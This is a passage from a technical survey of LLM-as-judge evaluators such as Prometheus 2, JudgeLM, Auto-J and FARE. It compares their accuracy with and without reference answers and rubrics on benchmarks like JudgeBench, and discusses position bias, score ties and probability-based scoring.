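But the prompts differ as well as the rubrics. FLASK draws heavily on datasets where each question has a settled answer, while BiGGen Bench includes many tasks with no single right answer, such as playing a role, drawing up a plan or writing a speech for a particular audience. A judge can often do without a reference on such tasks, so the choice of tasks could explain all of the difference in loss. Kim and colleagues don't report the losses by type of prompt on either test set, so we can't compare,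 for example, the losses on mathematics problems in the two sets.

To find out, researchers could score the BiGGen responses four times, using either the prompt's own rubric or a general one, with and without the reference. If removing the reference hurt scoring more under the general rubric, the specific rubrics must have supplied some of the same information as the reference. FLASK would allow the reverse test on a small scale, because Ye and colleagues wrote checklists for its 89 hardest prompts. They used the checklists to grade chatbots and to test whether padding a response changed its score, but not to measure the effect of removing references.

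### Removing the rubric

The 0.425 and 0.411 on FLASK are results for Prometheus 2 with a rubric but no reference answer. Kim and colleagues never test the model without a rubric, so a user who has neither a reference answer nor a rubric can't estimate its accuracy from this table.

The nearest evidence is again from a prompted judge. When Ye and colleagues removed the score descriptions from GPT-4-0613's prompt but kept the reference, its correlation fell from 0.732 to 0.696, a loss of 5%. Removing the reference caused a drop more than four times as large. However, GPT-4 was presumably still told which skill to score, so this test removes the detail of the rubric but probably not the criterion. A separate prompt that asked for one overall score, with a reference but no list of skills, gave a slightly lower correlation of 0.673. The result may not carry over to Prometheus 2, whose training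 prompts included an instruction to grade strictly by the rubric.

### Choosing between two responses without a reference

None of the paper's pairwise ranking tests on human preferences use reference answers, because the test sets don't include any. The table gives the percentage of pairs, excluding ties, on which each judge chose the response people preferred. Auto-J Eval contains 1,392 pairs from Auto-J's developers.

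| Judge | HHH Alignment | MT Bench human judgments | Auto-J Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 67.4 | 63.8 | 60.9 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 74.7 | 70.8 | 75.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 77.4 | 71.4 | 73.5 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 85.5 | 72.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 91.0 | 79.9 | 83.1 |

Training helps in every case, although the 8x7B model beats Mixtral by only half a point on MT Bench. As with the first Prometheus, there is no matching run with references.

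Kim and colleagues also had the judges score the two responses separately, as with the first Prometheus. On HHH Alignment, the 8x7B evaluator picked the preferred response 81.5% of the time, near GPT-4-1106's 83.7%, so the missing reference probably didn't confuse it much. But on MT Bench its accuracy was 61.7%, ten points lower than when it saw both responses together. Part of that drop may come from pairs that received equal scores, since a five-point scale can't separate two responses of similar quality.

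## JudgeLM and Auto-J: training for missing references and rubrics

Prometheus 2 may do worse without a reference answer partly because it was trained on few or no examples without one. Developers can train an evaluator to score without a particular input by leaving that input out of some or all of its training prompts. JudgeLM does this with the reference answer, and Auto-J does it with the rubric.

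### Reference drop in JudgeLM

JudgeLM compares two answers by scoring each from 1 to 10, and can then explain the scores. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) built it on the open chatbot Vicuna, in versions with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters. They took 105,000 prompts with reference answers from public instruction datasets and collected answers from 11 open models. GPT-4 then judged a pair of answers to each prompt twice, once with the reference and once without. Zhu and colleagues kept 5,000 of the prompts for testing.

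The JudgeLM paper calls training with references "reference support", which makes up for facts the evaluator doesn't know. Without a reference, one version of JudgeLM gave an 8 to an answer that describes Intel and AMD as cloud-software companies. A version trained and run with references gave it a 3.

"Reference drop" mixes both kinds of training. Zhu and colleagues removed the reference from a random selection of the training pairs and, for those pairs, used the judgment GPT-4 had made without it. To test the effect, they trained 7B evaluators on 3,500 examples each. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which each evaluator agreed with GPT-4. The number in parentheses is the evaluator's consistency, the percentage of pairs on which its verdict stayed the same when the two answers were swapped.

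| Training prompts | Tested without references | Tested with references |
|---|---|---|
| No references | 75.87 (73.45) | 73.09 (67.75) |
| References throughout | 75.69 (73.40) | 80.15 (81.23) |
| Reference drop | 76.86 (77.13) | 80.35 (81.24) |

The agreement figures are safer to compare within a column than across a row, because the two columns are probably scored against different GPT-4 judgments. GPT-4 changed its scores for most pairs once it had the reference, and Zhu and colleagues appear to have used the new judgments as the standard for the tests with references. In a separate comparison, GPT-3.5, a prompted judge, agreed with GPT-4 on 73.83% of pairs without references and 71.46% with them, so the test with references isn't simply easier.

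When tested without references, the evaluator trained with references throughout scores only 0.18 points below the one trained without them, a difference of about nine pairs in 5,000. Zhu and colleagues write that a mismatch between training and testing hurts in both directions, but here the unfamiliar prompt did almost no harm. This supports the view that Prometheus 2 loses accuracy mainly because it lacks the information in the reference. The comparison is imperfect because 3,500 examples may be too few to make an evaluator depend on one kind of prompt. JudgeLM also scores before it explains, so it can't fall into a habit of first listing how a response differs from the reference.

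The mismatch does hurt when an evaluator trained without references is given them. It finished seven points behind the evaluator trained with references, became less consistent, and on 29% of pairs shifted its verdict toward whichever answer came first. In one example, a user wants a sentence describing the Mona Lisa. One answer repeats itself and then drifts into advice about pets, while the other says only that Leonardo da Vinci made the painting. The evaluator scored them 4 and 7 without a reference, but 8 and 2 with one.

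Reference drop fixes this problem and adds about a point of agreement on prompts without references. These are single training runs, so the extra point could be chance, but the mixture didn't hurt performance at this scale.

### JudgeLM at full size

The results are less favorable with the full 100,000 training examples. The table compares plain evaluators, trained without references or any of the paper's techniques, with the finished JudgeLM models, which are trained with reference drop and with pairs in both orders.

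| Size | Plain, no reference | Finished, no reference | Finished, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 83.71 | 81.11 | 84.08 |
| 13B | 85.87 | 84.33 | 85.47 |
| 33B | 90.06 | 89.03 | 89.32 |

Without a reference, the finished models agree with GPT-4 less often than the plain ones at every size, by 1.0 to 2.6 points. One possible reason is that each training example with a reference replaces one without. The finished 7B model scores about as well as a plain one trained on 30,000 examples (81.43). Zhu and colleagues also rechecked the test labels by hand, so the two sets of results may use different versions of the labels. If the drop is real, a developer who will never have references would do better to train without them.

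The gap between the last two columns shrinks from three points to 0.3 as the model grows. Larger models may depend less on the reference because they can answer more of the questions without it. However, Prometheus 2 showed no such pattern, and the two columns probably have different answer keys here too.

A breakdown by subject for the 33B model shows no evidence that references help most with reasoning. With a reference, agreement with GPT-4 rises by 0.4 points on mathematics (about one pair in 250) and by 1.8 points on writing (about 11 pairs in 625). But agreement does not establish correctness, because without a reference GPT-4 may make the same arithmetic mistake as JudgeLM, and the test would count that as a success.

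The reference can be mixed in with other text, but it works better on its own. When Zhu and colleagues placed it in an unrelated 50-word paragraph, the 33B model's agreement fell from 89.32% to 87.78%. In a 400-word paragraph, it fell to 85.59%.

### How Auto-J learns its criteria

Auto-J is a 13B evaluator that never receives a reference answer or a rubric. In *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) sorted user requests into 58 scenarios, such as planning an event or correcting code, and wrote 332 criteria for them. For example, a plan should be clear, feasible, creative and thorough, and meet general criteria such as accuracy.

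The criteria enter the training data in three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives the criteria for the scenario, the request and two responses. It names the criteria that separate the responses, adds any other important differences, and chooses a winner or declares a tie.
2. The researchers discard the judgment if it contradicts an existing human preference. Otherwise they keep it and delete the criteria from the prompt.
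3. Auto-J learns to write the same judgment from the request and the responses alone.

GPT-4 explains its judgments in terms of the criteria, so to reproduce those judgments, Auto-J has to learn which criteria go with which kind of request. This knowledge is then in the model's weights, so the user doesn't have to supply it. In one example, Auto-J compares the purpose, tone, personalization and richness of information of two draft emails telling the family about Thanksgiving flights, though its prompt mentions none of these criteria.

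For single responses, Li and colleagues found that the criteria constrained GPT-4 too much. They had it write one critique with the criteria and one without, then merge the two. The critiques without criteria were shorter but included details that the criteria didn't cover.

The paper gives little evidence of what the criteria contribute. Li and colleagues first tried including them in Auto-J's input and report that those versions performed poorly, often just paraphrasing the criteria, but they give no figures. Their ablations test other things, such as whether writing an explanation lowers accuracy (it doesn't). They don't report training an evaluator on judgments that GPT-4 made without criteria. If such an evaluator did as well as Auto-J, the gains would have to come from something other than the criteria, such as discarding judgments that people disagreed with.

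Auto-J matched human preferences on 55.0% of the pairs in Auto-J Eval, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4 and 46.1% for the best other open model, Llama 2 70B. The test allows ties and counts a verdict only if it stays the same when the responses swap places, so these figures are lower than ordinary accuracy. Auto-J did best on functional writing, such as reports and job applications (61.7%), and worst on exam questions (38.9%). This fits the idea that a judge without a reference does worst on questions that have a right answer. However, GPT-4 also did worst on exam questions (51.4%), and the group contains only 72 pairs.

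### When the user can't change the criteria

Prometheus users can change the rubric, for example to score the pencil problem on clarity alone. Auto-J's prompt has no place for a rubric, and changing its criteria properly would require collecting new judgments and retraining it. Li and colleagues published the criteria, so users can at least read them.

Huang and colleagues rewrote Auto-J's prompt for factuality, toxicity and safety, and compared the results with those from the original prompt. Rewriting the prompt lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.4 points on three factuality tests and one toxicity test. They conclude that Auto-J has lost its general ability to follow instructions.

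Their own safety results don't fit this conclusion. On SALAD-Bench, where the judge picks the safer of two responses, Auto-J's accuracy was 71.8% with the original prompt and 86.9% with the rewritten one, so it evidently followed the new instruction at least some of the time. In the other four tests, Auto-J scored single responses, with a cutoff chosen to fit the data, and it may be less flexible in that role. Its usual criteria may also mislead it most on safety, since the more detailed and helpful answer to a dangerous request is often the less safe one. GPT-4 still did better on the same test, at 98.8%.

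### CritiqueLLM and R3

*CritiqueLLM* (Ke, Wen and colleagues, 2023) trained a 6B evaluator on nearly the same half-and-half mixture proposed in the previous section. Its training data for scoring single responses had 12,102 examples with a reference and 12,095 without. GPT-4 first wrote each critique with access to the reference, then rewrote it to remove direct comparisons with the reference while keeping the useful details. The rewritten critiques were used in the training examples without a reference. CritiqueLLM therefore learned to write critiques that contain knowledge its prompt doesn't provide, much as Auto-J learned its criteria.

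Ke and colleagues tested it on AlignBench, a benchmark that includes Chinese-language tasks, using human scores for eight models' responses. The table gives Pearson correlations with those scores.

| Judge | With reference | Without reference | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106 | 0.629 | 0.523 | 17% |
| ChatGPT | 0.443 | 0.292 | 34% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.474 | 0.302 | 36% |
| CritiqueLLM | 0.555 | 0.366 | 34% |
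| JudgeLM-13B | 0.450 | 0.170 | 62% |

CritiqueLLM loses a third of its correlation without a reference, even though it was trained as much on prompts without references as on prompts with them. ChatGPT and Mixtral, which were not trained as judges, lose about the same share. Training without references made CritiqueLLM a better judge than either of them, but it couldn't make up for the missing information.

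JudgeLM loses far more when the reference is removed, even though reference drop trained it to judge without one. The test may be unfair to it, since its base model works mainly in English and it normally compares two answers. To grade a single answer, Zhu and colleagues put the reference in place of the first answer and give it a 10 in advance, so without a reference JudgeLM has nothing to compare the answer with.

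Removing references hurts CritiqueLLM much less when its scores are averaged by model. When Ke and colleagues compared average scores for the eight models instead of scores for individual responses, its correlation fell only from 0.995 to 0.954. An evaluator can therefore rank chatbots well without references and still score individual answers unreliably.

Ke and colleagues also had CritiqueLLM criticize ChatGPT's answers without references, asked ChatGPT to revise them, and had GPT-4 grade the revisions with references. The average grade rose from 6.39 to 6.53 out of 10. It rose from 7.00 to 7.38 on open-ended questions, but fell from 6.16 to 6.00 on mathematics and from 5.32 to 5.14 on logic. When the researchers checked the failures by hand, they found misleading criticism of the reasoning. GPT-4's critiques lowered the logic grade more, to 4.46, but slightly raised the mathematics grade.

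There is less evidence for evaluators that accept any rubric. *R3* (2025) describes one that reached 83.5% on RM-Bench, a test for reward models. A reduced version scored 76.3%, but it was labeled "No Rubric No Explanation No Reasoning", so the missing rubric may not account for the whole drop.

### Unstable and crowded scores

A judge built for prompts without references still needs to score good responses differently from bad ones. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 12 judges on this, including Prometheus 2 7B and two sizes of Selene-1, another trained evaluator. They used 5,000 prompts, each with one response that GPT-4 preferred and one it rejected. Each judge scored every response ten times without a reference, at a setting that lets its output vary.

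The scores changed from run to run. For the most stable judges, such as Selene-1 70B, 70% to 80% of ratings matched the judge's most common score for the same response, compared with only 40% to 50% for Prometheus 2. The scores were also high. Selene-1 70B gave even rejected responses an average between 7 and 8 out of 10. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most responses look good when the judge has no reference to compare them with.

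High scores on a short scale lead to many ties. This table, calculated from their results on a scale of 1 to 5, shows how often each judge scored GPT-4's preferred response higher, the same or lower.

| Judge | Preferred higher (%) | Tie (%) | Preferred lower (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 50.1 | 42.5 | 7.4 |
| Selene-1 70B | 50.0 | 43.8 | 6.2 |
| Selene-1 Mini 8B | 23.3 | 58.9 | 17.8 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 20.6 | 60.3 | 19.1 |

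Selene-1 70B gives both responses the same rating in almost half of the pairs, but when its ratings differ, it is usually right. When Prometheus 2's ratings differ, it does little better than chance. A scale of 1 to 10 halves its ties, but it still gets as many of the remaining pairs wrong as right. In a later test on the same collection of prompts, with ties broken at random, Prometheus 2 chose correctly 62% of the time, so random variation in its ratings may have made the first result look worse.

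The study has no matching run with references, so it can't show how much of the instability and crowding comes from their absence. Judges might give unstable, generous scores even with a reference in the prompt.

### Reading the score from internal signals

Girrbach and colleagues fix this by taking the score from the judge's internal calculations instead of the number it writes. Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to each possible next word. These probabilities contain more detail than the final choice and are the same every time for the same prompt. The researchers tried three ways of using this information.

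A weighted score averages all the possible ratings according to their probabilities:

S = Σ k · p(k), for k from 1 to 10

Suppose a judge gives one response a 30% chance of a 7, a 60% chance of an 8 and a 10% chance of a 9. Its weighted score is 7.8. Another response with a 10% chance of a 7, a 60% chance of an 8 and a 30% chance of a 9 scores 8.2. The judge would most often output an 8 for both.

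A yes-or-no score is the probability the judge assigns to "yes" when asked whether the response is good. A probe is a small classifier trained on the judge's activations, the numbers inside the network, from just before it writes the rating. Unlike the other methods, a probe needs examples of better and worse responses to learn from.

The table gives average accuracy over ten sets of response pairs. For the written scores, the researchers broke ties at random.

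| Judge | Written score | Weighted score | Yes-or-no score | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.75 | – |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 | – |

Weighted scores add four to six points for Phi-4, Llama and Selene-1, but subtract ten for Qwen3. Qwen3's weighted scores and the yes-or-no scores for Llama and Selene-1 are exceptions to Girrbach and colleagues' claim that both kinds of score consistently match or beat written ones.

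Prometheus 2 fails completely at two of the methods because it learned to write feedback first and doesn't follow the instruction to answer with only a number or only "yes" or "no". The probe avoids this problem and raises Prometheus 2's accuracy from 0.66 to 0.73, so the model contains some information about quality that its written scores don't express. Prometheus 2 reached the same average when the researchers treated strong models' responses as better than weak models', so the probe's extra training data doesn't have to come from GPT-4's preferences.

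The methods help more with ranking than with matching a human score. Girrbach and colleagues collected responses from 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts and compared each judge's ranking with GPT-5-Mini's. Weighted scores raised Selene-1's rank correlation from 0.40 to 0.48 and Llama's from 0.30 to 0.45. But on benchmarks that required judges to reproduce ratings by people or GPT-4, Selene-1's average correlation barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.64, and Llama's fell slightly.

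All three methods use only what the judge has already worked out, so none of them supplies a missing answer. If a judge miscalculates the pencil problem and gets 385, it will probably assign most of the probability to high ratings, and the weighted score will be stable and finely graded but still reflect the same mistake.

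## JudgeBench: trained evaluators on reasoning problems without a reference

Most of the experiments so far compared evaluators' judgments with verdicts by people or GPT-4, either of which may share the evaluators' mistakes. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses problems with known answers. The judge sees one response that reaches the right answer and one that doesn't, and has to pick the right one without a reference. *JudgeBench* tested Prometheus 2, JudgeLM, Auto-J and several other trained evaluators this way.

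### Pairs with checkable answers

Tan and colleagues built the pairs in four steps:

1. They took hard questions with known answers from existing datasets. The knowledge questions are college-level multiple choice from MMLU-Pro, the reasoning and mathematics problems come from LiveBench, and the programming problems come from LiveCodeBench.
2. GPT-4o answered each question several times.
3. A program checked each response. For the LiveBench and MMLU-Pro questions, GPT-4o-mini checked it too, and the researchers dropped responses on which the two disagreed, usually because of a formatting slip.
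4. They kept the questions that GPT-4o had answered both correctly and incorrectly, and paired a correct response with an incorrect one.

JudgeBench contains 350 response pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. The same model wrote both responses in each pair, so they are similar in style and almost identical in average length (562 and 561 tokens). A judge therefore gains little by favoring long or polished answers.

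The selection makes the pairs especially hard for the model that wrote them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% as a judge on GPT-4o's pairs, but only 44.8% on a second set that Tan and colleagues built from Claude's own responses.

JudgeBench's labels depend only on the final answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found some reasoning pairs in which both responses reach the expected answer, so neither verdict is clearly right. These pairs lower the highest score a judge can fairly earn.

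### Scoring in both orders

Tan and colleagues show the judge each pair of responses in both orders, as in the Auto-J evaluation. The judge gets credit if it picks the correct response both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. If its verdict switches from one response to the other, it gets no credit for that pair.

For a judge that always picks one of the two responses, the rule amounts to

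score = a − d/2

where a is the share of individual verdicts that are right and d is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes. When the verdict changes, one of the two verdicts must be right, so the pair adds half a point to a but nothing to the score.

A judge can therefore score well below 50%. If it always picks the response shown first, half of its verdicts are right but its score is 0. If it picks at random for every verdict, it scores about 25%. A guessing judge would score 50% only if it guessed once per pair and kept that guess.

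Tan and colleagues treat 50% as chance and say most of the trained evaluators score far below it. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, give 25% as the random baseline for the same rule, which is correct for a judge that guesses independently each time.

### The 2024 results

The table gives scores in percent. Skywork's evaluators are newer than the other trained ones and start from Llama 3.1.

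| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Math | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM 7B | 9.1 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 16.7 | 13.1 |
| JudgeLM 7B | 23.4 | 29.6 | 32.1 | 11.9 | 25.1 |
| JudgeLM 33B | 32.5 | 49.0 | 33.9 | 19.0 | 35.7 |
| Auto-J 13B | 40.3 | 29.6 | 44.6 | 28.6 | 36.6 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 38.3 | 25.5 | 35.7 | 42.9 | 34.9 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 41.6 | 39.8 | 50.0 | 23.8 | 40.3 |
| Skywork 8B | 51.3 | 54.1 | 73.2 | 33.3 | 53.4 |
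| Skywork 70B | 55.8 | 55.1 | 73.2 | 47.6 | 57.4 |
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 44.2 | 48.0 | 66.1 | 61.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o, own answer first | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, own answer first | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| o1-preview, own answer first | 66.2 | 79.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 75.4 |

Prometheus 2, JudgeLM and Auto-J all score below GPT-4o. The early reasoning model o1-preview scores roughly twice as high as they do. Prometheus 2 7B performs at chance level on reasoning. In coding, it leads the 8x7B version by eight pairs out of 42, so the scores for single categories are rough.

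Much of the weakness is inconsistency. Prometheus 2 7B changed its verdict on 52% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, so by the formula up to 61% of its individual verdicts were right. The figure is probably a few points lower, because it gave no usable verdict in 73 of 700 trials. Skywork's 8B evaluator changed its verdict on 19% of pairs and got 63% of its verdicts right. The 19-point gap between their scores therefore overstates the difference in how well they recognize a correct answer, although a judge whose verdict depends on the order is still a poor source of reward.

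Technical problems account for some of the other low scores. PandaLM returned a tie in 479 of 700 trials. PandaLM and JudgeLM accept only 2,048 tokens, so Tan and colleagues cut off the beginnings of long responses.

Training still helped. Mistral 7B, which the paper gives as the base model of Prometheus 2 7B, scored 7.4% when prompted for only a verdict, because it picked the first response in 624 of 700 trials. Part of Prometheus 2's gain from training came from reducing this bias toward the first response.

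Prometheus 2 had a rubric for judging whether the responses were factually correct and well supported, but no judge received a reference, so the experiment can't show how much a reference would have helped. The scores are also outdated, since newer models have long overtaken the best judges in the table.

### Answering before judging

The two rows for GPT-4o come closest to a test of self-generated references. Under one prompt, GPT-4o must give a verdict without explanation. Under the other, from the chatbot benchmark Arena-Hard, it must answer the question itself, compare both responses with its answer, and then decide. The score rises from 50.9% with the first prompt to 56.6% with the second, or 20 more pairs judged correctly. The gain is largest in mathematics, at nine percentage points, while in coding GPT-4o judges one fewer pair correctly.

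The Arena-Hard prompt also lets the judge explain its reasoning and declare ties, and a pair still counts as correct if the judge declares a tie in one order and picks the right response in the other. To isolate the effect of the self-generated reference, Tan and colleagues would have needed a prompt that allows explanations and ties but doesn't ask for an answer first. Even if the reference caused the whole gain, GPT-4o was still wrong or inconsistent on 43% of pairs. GPT-4o had written both responses in every pair, so its new answer could easily repeat the mistake in the incorrect one.

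### Solving skill and judging skill

Tan and colleagues also had four models solve the JudgeBench problems. The table compares their accuracy as solvers with their scores as judges.

| Model | All: solving | All: judging | Math: solving | Math: judging | Coding: solving | Coding: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7 | 56.9 | 67.9 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
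| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 | 47.1 | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

(The paper prints Llama's solving scores for mathematics and reasoning the other way round, but the percentages fit whole numbers of questions only if they are swapped.)

The four models rank in the same order at judging answers as at solving the problems, and three of them have nearly equal overall scores on the two tasks. Tan and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to judge is closely tied to its ability to solve. The similar scores are weak evidence for this, because guessing earns about 25% when judging but at most about 10% when solving a ten-option question. The matching ranking is better evidence, but it covers only four models, and a stronger model may simply be better at both tasks.

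The categories differ more than the overall scores suggest. All four models judge mathematics at least slightly better than they solve it, perhaps because errors are visible in a written solution. In coding, where a judge has to find the bug in a program that looks right, they solve much better than they judge.

Later studies support the link between solving and judging ability but find limits to it. *S2J* (2025) found that evaluators with similar solving ability judge about equally well but often misjudge problems they can solve. According to *Variation in Verification* (2025), judging accuracy rises steadily with solving ability on problems of medium difficulty. On easy problems, strong solvers differ widely as judges, and on hard ones, extra solving ability improves judging little. The kind of task matters too. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that Sudoku and some mathematics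 problems are easier to check than their difficulty for solvers would suggest.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) gives a more hopeful result for frontier mathematics. Three models checked their own solutions step by step, and they consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. However, models can get some verdicts right by guessing, so the two shares aren't equally hard to achieve.

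### Open evaluators that reason before the verdict

Since 2025, many developers have used reinforcement learning to train open evaluators to reason before they give a verdict. The evaluator writes several judgments of the same pair of responses and is rewarded for each one that reaches the right verdict. Unlike Prometheus, an evaluator trained this way doesn't need to learn by imitating GPT-4's feedback.

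In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models this way on 22,000 pairs of responses, including 5,000 pairs for mathematics problems in which the worse response has a wrong answer. The resulting evaluators list criteria, write their own reference answers and recheck the responses. Because of the scoring rule, J1 8B scores only 42.0% on JudgeBench, although it picks the correct response 63.1% of the time in one order and 51.4% in the other.

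The evaluator in *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) first labels each prompt as reasoning or chat. For a reasoning prompt, it explicitly solves the problem and then compares the responses with its solution. For a chat prompt, it writes a rubric with weighted criteria. It thus generates its own version of the reference material that the user supplies for Prometheus.

Xu and colleagues avoid this in their FARE evaluators. They argue that a wrong self-generated reference can badly mislead a judge, and that writing a reference turns evaluation into a harder task. They train FARE without reinforcement learning. FARE generates four judgments for each training example, and the researchers fine-tune it on one that reached the right verdict, then repeat this with new examples. The training data contain 2.5 million examples, some with references and some without.

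The table gives JudgeBench scores under the original rule. The base-model column refers to the model just before evaluator training.

| Evaluator | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| J1 8B | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| J1 70B | 48.6 | 60.0 |
| RM-R1 14B | – | 46.9 |
| RM-R1 32B | – | 54.3 |
| FARE 8B | 48.3 | 55.7 |
| FARE 20B | 59.4 | 64.3 |

These evaluators do much better than Prometheus 2, but part of the improvement comes from stronger base models. FARE 20B's base model, gpt-oss-20B, scored 59.4% with no training as a judge. In the same comparison, the larger gpt-oss-120B, also an open general-purpose model, scored 70.3%, and GPT-5 scored 84.9%.

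*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) reports the latest JudgeBench results. With reasoning but no references, Claude Opus 5.5 reaches 94.7% and GPT-5.6 reaches 93.1%. The open model Qwen3.5-4B reaches 84.0% with reasoning, but only 65.6% without it. These scores don't penalize changed verdicts as the original rule does, so the fair comparison is with Prometheus 2 7B's estimated 61% or less, not its 34.9%. By that measure, a small open model from 2026 is only somewhat better than Prometheus 2 when it doesn't reason, and most of the progress appears when it does.

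Qwen3.5-4B shows a similar gain on RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four responses. Reasoning raises its accuracy from 72.3% to 85.0%, near GPT-5.6's 87.8%.

### Do they judge better, or solve the problem first?

An evaluator that does well without a reference may be writing its own reference answer, in which case it will still fail on problems it can't solve. Or it may have become better at comparing responses, an improvement that could carry over to prompts that don't pose a problem to solve.

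Results from two versions of RM-R1 7B support the solving explanation. One version started from an ordinary chat model and the other from a model already trained on long reasoning. On RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice small differences in content, the version with the reasoning base scored 83.9% in mathematics, against 67.0% for the other. In chat it did slightly worse, at 64.0% against 66.6%. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *RightDiff*. They also trained an 8B evaluator to list the differences between two responses, decide which ones matter and turn those into a rubric, a procedure that doesn't require it to solve the problem. This evaluator scored 73.1% in chat, well above both versions of RM-R1, and 75.9% in mathematics, below the version with the reasoning base.

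RM-R1's ablation is less clear. On the reasoning part of the original RewardBench, the 32B base model scored 86.3%, and plain reinforcement learning raised this to 94.4%. Adding rubrics made little difference. Having the evaluator sort prompts by type, to determine when it should solve the problem first, brought the score to 96.3%. Most of the gain therefore came before the sorting step, although an evaluator rewarded only for correct verdicts may learn to solve problems without being told to.

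*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) directly compares letting a judge reason with giving it a reference answer. It tests three small Qwen3 models, which can run with or without reasoning, as prompted judges. In one condition, the judge doesn't reason but receives a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning problems.

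| Model | No reasoning, no reference | No reasoning, with reference | Reasoning, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 51.5 | 50.1 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 65.8 | 74.4 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.1 | 85.7 | 96.1 |

The reference helps the two larger models a little under half as much as reasoning does. The smallest model gains nothing from it, so a judge needs some ability before it can use a reference. The rest of the improvement from reasoning may come from checking the responses more carefully. With reasoning, 96% of the 4B model's verdicts on a sample of RewardBench's reasoning problems also stayed the same when the order of the responses changed, up from 76% without it.

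But a better reference, or a better way of using it, might have closed the gap. Nobody checked Sonnet's answers, and RewardBench's reasoning problems include code, where a reference is less useful. Subramanian's results suggest the opposite of what Jayarao and colleagues found. He tested 14 decision models, which choose among fixed options without writing out reasoning. He gave them short reference answers from GPT-5.6 and asked them whether each response's final answer agreed with the reference. On JudgeBench, eleven of them scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, about the same as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning. Kev-4B, an open decision model, rose from 66.6% to 88.0% with the references, while Qwen3.5-4B reached 84.0% by reasoning alone.

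A good reference can therefore replace nearly all of the judge's reasoning on problems with a short final answer, but producing the reference still requires solving the problem, which GPT-5.6 did here. On RewardBench 2, which also includes prompts without a single right answer, the same references lowered the scores of the four strongest decision models by one to eight points compared with choosing directly between responses.

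Reasoning also helps on tasks where there is little to solve. On LLMBar, which tests whether a judge prefers the response that follows the instruction, reasoning raised Qwen3.5-4B's score from 67.3% to 84.7%. Newer evaluators seem to need references less because they are better at both solving problems and comparing responses, with solving more important in mathematics and comparison more important elsewhere. Jayarao and colleagues could have tested this further by giving references to the reasoning judges too. If a trustworthy reference added nothing, the judge's own reasoning would already have supplied what it needed. If the reference helped mainly on problems the judge couldn't solve, the judge would still depend on references for those problems.

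For open-ended prompts, the accuracy a judge gains from reasoning may not make it a better source of reward. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges of creative writing with and without reasoning. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a fixed set of labels, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, models reached a higher peak rating when trained with the judges that gave only a verdict. A larger judge model supplied both the labels and the ratings, and the two kinds of judge were trained by different methods, so reasoning itself may not explain the reversal.

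## Finance and maths answers judged with no reference, the judge's own and an expert's

On JudgeBench, GPT-4o judged somewhat better when it answered the question first, but its own answer could be wrong, and Tan and colleagues never gave it a correct one for comparison. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) did so in *No Free Labels*, where prompted judges graded the same responses with no reference, with a reference the judge had written itself, and with one that a person had written or corrected. The results below come from the April 2026 version of the paper.

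### The questions and the human labels

Of the 200 questions, 160 come from BFF-Bench, a new benchmark for which financial analysts wrote both the questions and worked answers. The questions come in pairs, and the second follows up on the first. One pair starts with how an accounting standard treats short leases, then asks how a two-year lease on telephones affects a company's accounts. Each question took about an hour to create, and the team checked every answer at least twice. The other 40 questions are the mathematics and reasoning items of MT-Bench, whose reference answers Krumdick and colleagues corrected by hand. In the tables below, both sets of answers count as expert references.

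Six models answered all 200 questions: Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi-4, Yi 1.5 34B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o. Three people marked each of the 1,200 responses as correct, incorrect or not sure, and a response with any wrong part counted as incorrect. The researchers dropped about 13% of the responses for lack of a clear verdict, which left 1,036 to grade one at a time. They also made 604 pairs of one correct and one incorrect response to the same question.

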